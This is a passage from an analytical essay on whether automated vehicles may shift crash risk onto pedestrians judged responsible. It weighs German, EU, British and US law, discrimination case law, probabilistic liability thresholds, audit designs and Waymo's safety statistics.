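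Apart from GPT-4o, all the models in this study are small, and none is among the strongest available in late 2026. Small models are still relevant because a vehicle's software has to run quickly and on board. Most of the models stopped more often when they had no information about the pedestrian's traits, so removing those details from the input might help. But excusing children and people with dementia requires some of those details.

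### Measuring responsibility scores by group

None of these studies compares responsibility scores between groups. The Austin data comes closest, because Geisslinger and colleagues' score r is based partly on traffic violations. If a planner set r to 0.5 for each violation and 0 otherwise, the average r would be about 0.058 for people with dark skin and about 0.041 for people with light skin. The detection studies bear on the score less directly, through errors in the positions and speeds that the software uses. Research on yielding and on Moral Machine dilemmas is relevant mainly if developers train a score on drivers' behaviour or people's opinions.

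Yoldas and colleagues' method of changing only the description of the person would work well for testing a language model that assigned responsibility, but would be almost useless for testing a score based on movement. Changing a pedestrian's skin colour does not change her position or speed, so such a score would pass the test every time, even if the cameras detected her late or her neighbourhood had no crossings.

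A better test would run the whole system, from camera to score, on real footage. Independent reviewers would use the same footage and a map of usable crossings to judge whether each person had created a danger and could reasonably have avoided it. The developer could then compare how often the system blamed blameless people in each group.

This would take far more video than researchers collected in Austin. Their cameras recorded about 115 unlawful crossings that involved a vehicle. If people with dark skin made up the same share of these as of all unlawful crossings, they would account for only about 12, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

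## What law and official guidance permit

German law forbids an automated vehicle from weighing human lives by personal characteristics, but leaves open whether the vehicle may consider what people did. Elsewhere, the rules on automated driving mostly do not address how a vehicle should choose whom to harm when harm is unavoidable, and general discrimination law may not apply to that choice.

### The German ethics rules

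The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by Germany's transport minister, published twenty rules. For unavoidable accidents, rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on "personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, although it states that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The rule forbids parties who generate mobility risks from sacrificing people who are not involved.

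This last part is compatible with the ban on personal features, because involvement depends on a person's role in traffic and not on a trait. But it is unclear who counts as involved, and neither of two possible readings depends on fault. The Commission's discussion is mainly about the vehicle's user, who has no duty to die for others but may not sacrifice a bystander to save himself. If only the people in the vehicle are involved, the rule protects both Ana and Ben from them but gives no basis for choosing between Ana and Ben. On a broader reading, Ana is involved because she has entered the road, and the vehicle may not swerve at Ben to save her. That resembles Hübner and White's rights version and has the same drawback, since the man with the walking frame is also in the road and would count as involved too.

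In Rule 8, the Commission explains why it did not go further. A choice between one life and another depends on the particular situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people involved, so programmers cannot standardise it or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. The Commission says that a human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but that a court looking back at the circumstances may find him not culpable. Programmers cannot readily turn that judgement into a general rule for future crashes.

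Rule 8 is a good reason not to claim that any programmed choice is right. But the vehicle will still do something, and always braking in its lane is also a standard. The rule is a stronger objection to responsibility scores, because they are standardised assessments of behaviour that the Commission considers unpredictable.

The Commission also discusses a 2006 decision in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. The Commission thinks the case of software could be different, because programmers write it before anyone knows who will be hurt. In its view, programming that minimises the number of victims might be justified if it reduced every road user's risk equally. It compares this to compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand even though it will harm a few people.

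A discount for responsibility does not fit that argument. It can raise the total expected harm, as it does in Ana and Ben's case, and it protects some people by exposing others to more risk. A supporter could reply that anyone can avoid that risk by waiting for the signal. That reply is closer to Scanlon's argument about the value of choice, and it does not cover people who have no reasonable way to comply.

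### Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act

In 2021 Germany added section 1e to its Road Traffic Act. According to the government's bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), an autonomous vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system that, in translation:

- (a) is designed to avoid and reduce harm;
- (b) if it must harm one legally protected interest or another, takes account of their importance, with the protection of human life having the highest priority; and
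- (c) in the event of an unavoidable alternative danger to human lives, provides for no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics.

The explanatory notes give the Commission's examples of personal characteristics: age, sex, and physical or mental constitution. They do not mention conduct.

Kriebitz and colleagues consider a vehicle that must hit either a jaywalker or someone who is obeying the law. They doubt that obeying the law in a given situation is a characteristic comparable to ethnicity, age or body size, but they want public authorities to decide this because companies lack the moral legitimacy to do so.

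On the more natural reading, crossing on red is not a personal characteristic. The examples all describe what a person is like, whereas someone who crosses on red today may wait tomorrow. A record of past traffic offences would be a harder case, because it would apply to the person at every crossing.

Clause (a) may prohibit a discount even if clause (c) permits one. Clause (a) requires a system designed to reduce harm, and a system that directs the vehicle at Ana accepts more expected harm than one that swerves. A manufacturer could answer that the clause applies to the design as a whole, not to each manoeuvre, but it would have to defend that interpretation.

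Clause (c) is a greater obstacle to the exemptions that would make a discount fair, because the government's examples include age and mental constitution. The Act might therefore permit a crude discount but forbid a manufacturer to exempt children and people with dementia from it.

The three clauses omit the Commission's rule about uninvolved people. Elsewhere, section 1e treats these people the same as road users, because the vehicle must refuse a remote supervisor's order if the manoeuvre would endanger either group.

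The ordinance that implements the Act, reproduced on the legal website Verkehrslexikon, requires a vehicle to avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking, or by an evasive manoeuvre that endangers neither its occupants nor anyone else. So the vehicle has no duty under this provision to swerve at Ben. If it can save its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's lives, it may not rank the protection of those people below that of the occupants. Kauppinen's proposal to put a larger share of the risk on users seems compatible with this, because the ordinance does not forbid ranking outsiders higher. But the ordinance defines an unavoidable danger to life as a conflict between occupants and outsiders, and has no rule for a choice between two pedestrians.

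Recent amendments have not resolved the question Kriebitz and colleagues raised. A January 2026 bill lets vehicles with EU type approval operate without a separate German permit (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2026). As drafted, it does not change the clause on personal characteristics, which those vehicles must still satisfy. The Bundestag passed the bill in March, and the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, consented in May (Bundesrat, *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2026).

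Courts have had little opportunity to interpret the clause. The German parliament's research service reported in May 2026 that manufacturers had not introduced autonomous vehicles in significant numbers and the vehicles could operate only in approved areas (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Autonomes Fahren*, 2026).

### European rules and recommendations

Since 2022, an EU regulation has set the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. According to *Top priority* (2024), an article on a Slovak law faculty's blog, the regulation requires these vehicles to operate without discrimination based on personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. This requirement is similar to the German clause and leaves the same question about conduct open.

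The regulation is more specific about preventing the crash. Under its test scenarios, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. The regulation lists crossing outside a crosswalk among the events manufacturers should consider, and it makes no exception to these duties for people who cross unlawfully.

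The regulation also sets a minimum time for avoiding someone who suddenly enters the vehicle's lane. At 50 km/h it is 1.41 seconds, during which the vehicle travels about 20 metres. If Ana steps out further ahead than that, and she was visible to the vehicle for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, it must avoid her however reckless she was. A responsibility score could matter only if she stepped out closer than that.

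When a pedestrian crosses too fast for the vehicle to avoid a collision, the manufacturer may switch to reducing the harm only if it can show that this makes occupants and other road users safer. A responsibility discount that increased total harm would have difficulty passing that test. For automated parking, the regulation requires special attention to children and prams. A vehicle may therefore recognise a child in order to drive more carefully, at least in a car park, but this does not establish that it may use her age to choose between harming her and harming someone else.

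*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added requirements for automated parking and removed the limit of 1,500 vehicles per type per year for that use. It did not change the rules on unavoidable harm.

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2020 report by a group of experts for the European Commission, takes a more statistical approach. It recommends reducing inequalities between categories of road users, since pedestrians and cyclists face more danger than people in cars. It says regulators may be unable to prescribe exactly what a vehicle does in an unavoidable crash. According to the report, the vehicle's behaviour can still be ethical if it results from continuously distributing risk in a way that improves road safety and equality between those categories.

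These recommendations are not binding, but they support planners like the one Geisslinger and colleagues built, except for its responsibility term. Ana belongs to a vulnerable category whatever the colour of her light, so the experts' concern for equality would tend to give her more protection, while a responsibility score would give her less.

### Britain, the United Nations and the United States

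Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. These must be designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. In June 2025 the government asked for evidence on what the principles should contain, and aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. The Act itself has no rule about whom a vehicle should spare. The comparison with human drivers does not provide one, because a driver can be careful and competent without ever having had to choose whom to spare.

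The safety principles could fill this gap, and ministers must consider equality when they write them. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached that duty by failing to take reasonable steps to check its facial recognition software for racial or sex bias. By the same reasoning, ministers should find out how often responsibility scores are wrong about different groups before allowing them.

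UN rules limit how much risk an automated vehicle may create, but they don't specify who should bear it. Kriebitz and colleagues quote a UN framework under which an automated vehicle must not cause any "non-tolerable risk". The planned UN regulation on automated driving, which its drafters hoped would be adopted in June 2026, uses a similar standard. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a paper by the German industry association Bitkom, describes that standard as the absence of unreasonable risk to occupants and other road users. A vehicle could meet it equally well whether it favoured Ana or Ben.

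Bitkom wants Germany to adopt the same wording. The German ordinance currently allows approval only if a vehicle does not endanger life and limb, and Bitkom objects that no activity is free of risk. This criticism is reasonable. The change would also let a manufacturer describe openly how its planner distributes the remaining risk without seeming to admit that the vehicle fails the test.

US federal safety standards mainly cover a vehicle's equipment and how well it protects people in a crash. In guidance issued in 2016, the government asked manufacturers to consider ethics and to resolve conflicts between the safety of different road users openly and with public input. It replaced this in 2017 with voluntary guidance that left the topic out. Since 2021, companies have had to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, but the reports don't show how a vehicle's software weighed one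 person's risk against another's.

### How courts separate status from conduct

American courts have discussed the distinction between status and conduct most directly in cases about punishment. In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to be addicted to narcotics. The Court said that a state could punish someone for using or selling drugs, but that punishing addiction itself was cruel and unusual.

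In *Powell v. Texas* (1968), an alcoholic convicted of being drunk in public argued that he could not help it. Four justices upheld the conviction because Texas had punished him for being in a public place while drunk, not for being an alcoholic. Justice White provided the fifth vote but thought the result might differ for someone who could neither resist drinking nor stay out of public places, for example because he had no home. White's concern resembles Kauppinen's condition of a reasonable alternative.

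The Court gave less weight to that concern in *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024), which upheld penalties for camping on public property. The majority reasoned that the ban punished conduct because it applied to anyone who camped there, whether they were homeless or backpacking on holiday. The three dissenting justices replied that everyone has to sleep, so the ban in effect punished people with no access to shelter for being homeless.

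If courts treated a responsibility score the same way, being in the road would count as conduct even for the wheelchair user whose route has no kerb ramps. But the case decided only what the Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment forbids. It does not establish that someone with no alternative is responsible for a danger, and the majority noted that such a person might still have other defences, such as necessity.

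In discrimination cases, courts are sometimes less willing to separate an activity from the group that does it. In *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic* (1993), Justice Scalia wrote that "a tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews." If a law targets an activity for no good reason, and almost everyone who does it belongs to one group, a court can presume an intent to disfavour that group. The Court did not presume this of the protesters in the case, who were blocking abortion clinics, because people can oppose abortion for reasons other than hostility to women.

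In *Christian Legal Society v. Martinez* (2010), a student society excluded people who engaged in gay relationships and did not regard those relationships as wrong. The society said it excluded them for their conduct and beliefs, not their sexual orientation. The Court declined to draw that distinction and upheld the law school's refusal to officially recognize the society.

A British case shows that a criterion matching a protected trait can be unlawful even when the motive for using it is good. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she got in free and he had to pay. The council wanted to help people with less money, but the House of Lords held by three to two that the policy was direct sex discrimination, because Mr James would have got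 in free if he had been a woman.

Crossing on red does not identify any group, unlike wearing a yarmulke or reaching a pension age that depends on sex. In Haddad and colleagues' Austin data, people of every skin tone sometimes broke crossing rules but mostly followed them. If software instead gave a higher score to anyone travelling along the road on small wheels at walking pace, most of those people would be wheelchair users, and a court might reasonably disregard the neutral description.

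### Tests for a neutral rule with unequal effects

When a rule matches a trait less closely, its unequal effects must be justified. British courts ask whether the rule has a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether a less harmful rule would do as well, and whether the benefits outweigh the harm to the disadvantaged group. EU law similarly requires a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary.

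The EU Court of Justice applied this test to a Bulgarian electricity company in *CHEZ* (2015). The company usually installed meters at a height of about 1.7 metres, but in a mainly Roma district it put them 6 or 7 metres up, where residents could hardly read them. It said this was because people there often tampered with meters. The Court accepted that preventing tampering was a legitimate aim, but told the Bulgarian court to consider whether the company could prevent it in another way, and whether stigmatising the whole district made the practice disproportionate. The closest equivalent in traffic would be software that assigned more responsibility to every pedestrian in a neighbourhood because jaywalking was common there.

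The American counterpart is disparate impact, which has three steps in employment law. An employee must first show that a particular practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer does, the employee can still win by identifying an effective, less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

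In April 2025, President Trump declared a policy of eliminating this kind of liability as far as possible and ordered federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed such liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so employees can still sue under the three-step test, but federal agencies are much less likely to bring such cases.

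### Would a discount for unlawful crossing pass?

If the European and American tests applied to a vehicle that discounted the risk to anyone who crossed away from a marked crossing, the discount should fail both. Its aim of protecting bystanders who did not create the danger is legitimate. But in the invented city, most of the flags against group G were wrong, so the discount would often put blameless people at greater risk. The manufacturer could also protect bystanders with a less harmful rule that flagged people only where a crossing was near.

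The narrower rule would have a much better chance, because its flags were correct even though it flagged one group more often than the other. A real system would make mistakes, so the manufacturer would need evidence of its error rate in each group. The manufacturer would also have to explain why braking in the lane did not protect bystanders well enough.

An injured pedestrian might be unable to make these arguments. Most discrimination laws cover particular relationships, such as those between employers and workers or businesses and customers, and a pedestrian is not the manufacturer's customer.

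| Law | Does it cover a private manufacturer's choice between pedestrians? | Does it cover unintended unequal effects? |
|---|---|---|
| German Act and EU approval rules | Yes | Unclear, since they address weighting by characteristics |
| Britain's Equality Act | Probably not, though it covers public bodies that approve or operate vehicles | Yes, unless justified |
| EU equality directives | Probably not, since they cover mainly work, goods and services | Yes, unless justified |
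| US Constitution's equal protection clause | No, only government action | No, it requires a discriminatory purpose |
| US law on recipients of federal money | Only if the organisation receives such money | Not in private lawsuits |

The EU directives cover race and sex in the supply of goods and services, but age, disability and religion only in employment. So even a passenger, who is a customer, might have no claim under them for unequal treatment based on disability. However, many EU countries have broader laws of their own.

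A pedestrian could instead sue for her injuries under ordinary accident law. She might argue that the vehicle was defectively designed because it exposed her to greater risk based on a faulty score. In many legal systems, the court could reduce her compensation if her carelessness contributed to the crash. Unlike the vehicle, the court could hear why she was in the road before deciding how much responsibility to assign her.

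## Deciding when liability is uncertain

A vehicle has a fraction of a second to judge why Ana is in the road, so its software can at best estimate the probability that she is liable. Someone has to decide how high that probability must be before the vehicle exposes her to more risk.

### The probability threshold

Suppose Ana is liable with probability p, and liability reduces the weight of harm to her by a fraction d, much as r does in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner. The average weight of harm to her is then 1 − pd, so by the earlier calculation the vehicle should go straight only if pd exceeds about 0.36. If liability halves the weight, d is 0.5 and p must exceed about 0.71.

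More generally, suppose swerving would lower Ana's expected harm by a and raise Ben's by b. The vehicle should go straight if

pd > 1 − b/a.

The probability that the software needs therefore depends on how unequal the stakes are.

| Ana's gain from a swerve, compared with Ben's loss | pd must exceed | p must exceed, if d is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times as large | 0.67 | No probability is high enough |
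| 1.56 times as large (the original figures) | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 1.1 times as large | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 |

With the original figures, the signal from the invented city falls well short for both groups. Crossing away from a marked crossing indicates liability 12% of the time in group G and 44% in group H, so if d is 0.5, pd is about 0.06 for G and 0.22 for H.

A single responsibility score combines the probability that someone is liable (p) with the degree of liability (d), so it can give the same result for different cases. A score of 0.4 could describe someone who is certainly liable to a modest degree (p = 1, d = 0.4), or someone who is equally likely to be highly liable or blameless (p = 0.5, d = 0.8). A planner using only the score would treat these people identically, although half of the people in the second position have done nothing to lose any right. Developers should therefore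 record p and d separately.

Lazar's *In Dubious Battle* considers two ways for people who believe in rights to act when they do not know whether killing someone is permissible. They could apply a fixed standard of proof, like the "beyond a reasonable doubt" of criminal trials, or they could fit rights into decision theory, which weighs each possible mistake by its probability. Lazar rejects the fixed standard and endorses the decision-theoretic approach.

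There is a further reason to doubt that the criminal standard is the right model for traffic. When a court wrongly acquits a man, nobody else goes to prison in his place, but a vehicle that gives Ana the benefit of the doubt swerves at Ben, who is certainly blameless.

### When weak evidence breaks a tie

Weighing probabilities has an awkward result when the two risks are equal, because any p above zero decides the choice. Exact ties will be rare, but when the risks are nearly equal, even a small p can decide it.

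Suppose a vehicle must hit either a blameless bystander or a pedestrian from G whom the software has flagged for crossing outside a crosswalk, and the harm would be the same. In 100 such crashes, a vehicle that chose by coin toss would hit 50 bystanders and 50 pedestrians, about 44 of them blameless. A vehicle that always chose the flagged pedestrian would hit 100 pedestrians, about 88 of them blameless. Using the flag therefore lowers the total number of blameless victims from about 94 to 88, but doubles the number among flagged members of G.

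In any single crash, there is a reasonable case for using the flag, because the bystander is certainly blameless and the pedestrian may not be. Lazar argues in other work that how seriously a killing wrongs the victim can depend on how likely it was that the victim was not liable. On that view, hitting the bystander is only slightly worse, since the pedestrian is 88% likely to be blameless too.

A manufacturer, however, writes a single rule to cover every crash its vehicles will have. Suppose a vehicle in the invented city must hit one of two pedestrians, one from G and one from H, each on a randomly chosen trip. The software steers at whichever pedestrian it has flagged, and picks at random if it has flagged both or neither. The vehicle will hit the member of G 58% of the time. If the flags were accurate, it would do so 48% of the time, because blameworthy crossing is more common in H. Bolinger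 describes a similar pattern in self-defence, where the risk of mistaken force is concentrated on groups that people already suspect.

One remedy is to ignore any signal that is wrong more often than right, which would exclude this flag for both groups. Lazar would presumably object that this is another fixed threshold. But a manufacturer can announce the rule in advance, and it stops a pattern that nobody would notice in a single crash.

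Another remedy is a weighted lottery. Suppose the flagged person's chance of bearing the risk rises from 1/2 when p is 0 to 4/5 when p is 1. Software without data on group membership would treat each flag as 23% likely to be right (12 out of 52), so a flagged pedestrian facing an unflagged one would have about a 57% chance of bearing the risk. The vehicle would then hit the member of G about 51% of the time. The lottery limits how much weak evidence affects who is put at risk, though it does not improve the evidence.

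### Using a protected trait to improve the estimate

Software could make p more accurate by using group membership itself. Suppose a vehicle must hit one of two flagged pedestrians, one from each group, and the harm would be equal. A coin toss would hit a blameless person about 72% of the time. Always hitting the member of H would hit a blameless person about 56% of the time. Using the trait would spare about 16 blameless people in every 100 such crashes, but it would put the whole risk on members of H for doing the same thing as members of G.

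*Statistical Evidence* (2022) could support this. It argues that we should not discount statistical evidence, and that it should be enough on its own for a criminal conviction. If that is right, a manufacturer that refuses to use the trait is accepting 16 avoidable injuries to blameless people because it dislikes the kind of evidence it would have to use to prevent them.

Many people's intuitions go the other way. In *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence*, Bolinger notes that we may believe Alex is guilty if a witness who is 80% likely to be accurate says so, but not because 80% of a group he belongs to are guilty. She suggests that this may reflect a general constraint on rational inquiry rather than a deep defect in statistical evidence, since how much support we need before taking something to be true plausibly depends on how bad it would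 be to be wrong.

That constraint still applies to a vehicle that multiplies by the probability of liability without assuming that anyone is liable. The vehicle still hits one person, and she suffers the same impact whether p was 0.44 or 1.

Enoch and Spectre, in *Statistical Resentment*, consider what is wrong with blaming people based on statistics alone. Resenting a colleague for speaking ill of you is justified only if he did so and you have adequate evidence that he did. This point has less force against a planner if Kauppinen is right that a person can be liable without being blameworthy.

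*Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security* argues, without relying on blame, that anyone who risks harming other people's protected interests must be disposed to guard against harming them wrongly, and that a state that relies on bare statistics makes defendants wrongfully insecure. A flagged member of H is insecure in a similar way. If other members of H began to ignore crossings more often, her risk would rise though she had changed nothing. But the member of G can also appeal to security, because he is 88% likely to be blameless and a coin toss gives him an even chance of injury.

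Group statistics are also less precise than they look. *Demographic statistics in defensive decisions* (Bolinger, 2019) argues that most of them face a reference class problem, because everyone belongs to many groups with different rates and it is unclear which rate applies. In the Austin crossing data, for example, the gap in rule-breaking between people with dark and light skin was far smaller at night than overall. Bolinger adds that even statistics without this problem do not support probabilities large enough to matter. This argument is persuasive for violent attacks, which are rare in every group, but less persuasive here because the flag already records something the person did.

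The best reply to the accuracy argument is that group membership is a substitute for a missing fact, the distance to a crossing. A manufacturer that can get a map of crossings has no good reason to use the trait.

Age is different because a map cannot show whether a child understands a red signal. Age can be a fair reason to lower p, since being seven affects what this child could understand, while belonging to H shows only how often other people ignored a crossing.

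### Comparing the designs

When liability is uncertain, a manufacturer can ignore responsibility, count only clear and public breaches of a rule, cap the discount, use a lottery, or direct risk to the vehicle's user by default.

A vehicle can ignore responsibility in two ways. It can minimise total harm, or it can follow a rule that Koopman and Widen (2024) suggest in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. Under this rule, a vehicle that is likely to harm someone may manoeuvre to reduce that harm, but may not harm anyone whom its existing path would have spared. Koopman and Widen accept that the rule may not be optimal, but defend using it until people agree on something better because it is simple to define and build.

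The table applies these designs to four cases. The first three use Ana and Ben's risk figures. In the fourth, Jerry's car must endanger either him or Janey, and the harms are equal. The invented assumptions are:

- 90% of people who step off the kerb on red are liable, and d is 0.5 for a clear breach.
- The vehicle arrives too late to see when the man with the walking frame set out, so p is 0.3 for him.
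- The capped design uses all the evidence but never discounts anyone's harm by more than 30%.
- The lottery starts from what a harm-minimising vehicle would do and moves toward a 4/5 chance of endangering the suspected person as p rises to 1.

| Design | Ana or Ben | Man with the walking frame or Ben | Woman fleeing an unseen attacker, or Ben | Jerry or Janey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise total harm | Ben | Ben | Ben | Even chance |
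| Spare anyone not already in the path | Ana | The man | The woman | Janey |
| Clear, public breaches only | Ana | Ben | The woman | Even chance |
| Discount capped at 30% | Ben | Ben | Ben | Jerry, if using a car counts |
| Lottery | Ana, 72% | The man, 24% | The woman, 72% | Jerry, 80% |
| Default to the user | Ben | Ben | Ben | Jerry |

Under Kauppinen's principles, the risk should fall on Ana in the first case, on Ben in the next two and mostly on Jerry in the last. No design matches all of these verdicts, because the software cannot distinguish Ana from the fleeing woman.

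Minimising harm wrongs Ben in the first case, because Ana created the danger and the vehicle makes Ben bear it. An auditor could recalculate each person's risk from the vehicle's records and check that the vehicle chose the path with the lowest total risk.

Koopman and Widen's rule protects Ben but, like Hübner and White's rights version, lets the greater harm fall on the man with the walking frame and the fleeing woman. It also protects Jerry rather than Janey, only because his car was already heading toward her. An auditor would need to compare the path the vehicle took with the path it was on when the danger became apparent, which is fairly easy if the vehicle records both.

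Counting only clear breaches gives the right answer for Ana and for the man. It gives the wrong answer for people with hidden excuses, such as the fleeing woman, and for children the software mistakes for adults. This is the easiest responsibility rule for an outsider to check, because reviewers can watch the footage to see whether the person stepped off after the light changed, whether the signal was working and whether the software overlooked a visible excuse. They can then compare the share of wrong flags in each group.

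If the discount is capped at c, the vehicle will never put more than 1/(1 − c) units of harm on a suspected person to spare a bystander one unit. For a cap of 30%, that limit is about 1.43 units. In Ana's case the ratio is 1.56, so the vehicle swerves and wrongs Ben. The cap does not help in near-ties, where even a tiny discount decides the choice, so blameless people whom the software often flags can still bear most of its mistakes. An auditor could replay recorded scenes with the discount switched off, list the choices that change, and check whom the discount harmed.

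With a lottery, some mistakes happen by design, because the vehicle would steer at Ben one time in five even if Ana were certainly liable. A lottery is also the hardest design to check from real crashes. If the manufacturer promised a 4/5 chance but used 3/5, there would still be about a 17% chance that the suspected person bore the risk in at least eight of ten crashes. An auditor would have to inspect the software, run it thousands of times in simulation and require a tamper-proof record of each random draw.

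Assigning harm to the user by default mainly wrongs people with no other reasonable way to travel, such as the blind woman in a village without buses. The rule doesn't help decide between two pedestrians, but an auditor can test it without judging anyone's conduct on the road.

### Too few crashes to audit

Real crashes will provide very little evidence about any design. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In that distance, its vehicles were in seven crashes that injured pedestrians, and perhaps none of those involved a choice between two people. Seven crashes are too few to determine whether a responsibility score is biased. Auditors will have to rely on simulations and on replaying ordinary footage, in which pedestrians break rules every day without anyone getting hurt.

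They also need better reporting. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), American companies must report crashes but not the miles their vehicles drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

Koopman and Widen also want auditors to count every crash, including those that were someone else's fault. They imagine robotaxis that get rear-ended twice as often as human-driven cars. The trailing driver takes the blame each time, but the robotaxis still make the road more dangerous. A manufacturer could hide a similar problem by leaving out crashes in which the other person had a high responsibility score, and a biased score would hide injuries to some groups more than others.

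They also propose that there be no net transfer of risk onto vulnerable groups, including children, older people, people with sensory or mobility impairments and people with darker skin. This is a useful test of a responsibility score because it measures injuries rather than how the software makes decisions. But a transfer can be fair. If a city built better crossings in G's neighbourhoods and members of H still ignored the crossings in their own, accurate scores would put more risk on H. An auditor who finds a transfer should therefore check whether the people bearing the risk were liable before calling the score unfair.

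### Should automated vehicles stay out of some places?

Kauppinen thinks that people are fairly good at telling recklessness from an honest mistake, and that software is not. He takes this as a reason, though not a decisive one, to restrict automated driving where vehicles often interact with people. He considers three policies:

- Keep automated vehicles off the road until they can judge liability about as well as people do. This would follow from the absolutist view that no benefit to others can justify violating a person's fundamental rights. Kauppinen does not want to go that far.
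- Accept some violations of rights if the cases are rare enough and the safety benefits large enough.
- Require a human driver to take over where the risk of hitting people is high. Kauppinen expects that this would cause more accidents in total but save some innocent people.

When he wrote, automated vehicles sometimes failed to recognise stop signs or the colour of a traffic light. Their safety record has improved greatly since then. Waymo compares its crash count with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

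| Crashes, through June 2026 | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 82% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% fewer |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% fewer |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% fewer |

These are the company's own calculations, but the independent IIHS study also found reductions. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, there were 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in reportable crashes was smaller in San Francisco, at 35%, and there was no reduction in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo has not yet driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths alone.

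The pedestrian figures make the third policy hard to defend. Human drivers would have had about 93 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with Waymo's seven. Even if everyone Waymo injured was blameless, human drivers would injure fewer blameless pedestrians only if more than 92% of the people they hit were liable, which is very unlikely. The estimate of 93 includes an allowance for unreported injury crashes. Without that allowance, the estimate would be about 63 and the threshold would be about 89%.

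The comparison is with average drivers, some of whom are drunk or distracted, so a sober professional would do better. But a person who only supervises a vehicle may do worse. IIHS warns that supervising partly automated cars is monotonous, which can cause fatigue and lapses in attention. Geisslinger and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers in an emergency act mainly on instinct. Kauppinen's driver Ricky realises why the students are in the road, but many real drivers would have no time to think about it.

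Supporters of rapid deployment add that delay also harms people. When its vehicles were driving a little over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, a two-year pause would have led to about 90 more such crashes. Waymo also cites a study from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that deploying vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of American state highway safety offices, complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

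This reply is strong against a general ban, but reducing total harm does not excuse every way of doing it. Koopman and Widen imagine vehicles that halve road deaths but kill only children getting on or off school buses. They point out that a person who saves a thousand lives does not earn "a coupon for one free homicide". Waymo's figures show no sign of risk moving from vehicle occupants to pedestrians or cyclists, since injury crashes fell for all three groups. But its published comparison does not break injuries down by the victim's age, disability or race.

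The school bus example also resembles a real case. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, in November 2026 the US road safety regulator began to examine whether a software update had stopped Waymo's vehicles from driving past school buses with their stop arms out. Most of the incidents reported to the regulator came after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo's earlier recall filing reported no collisions.

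Children leaving a bus are among the people least likely to be liable, so a vehicle that cannot reliably stop for them is a good candidate for a local restriction. The restriction would be based on how the vehicle drives, not on its inability to know what people are thinking. A city could keep the vehicles away from schools at the start and end of the day, or require them to drive slowly enough to stop for a child who runs out. Both measures would preserve the safety benefits elsewhere, and at a low enough speed the vehicle would rarely have to choose whom to hit.
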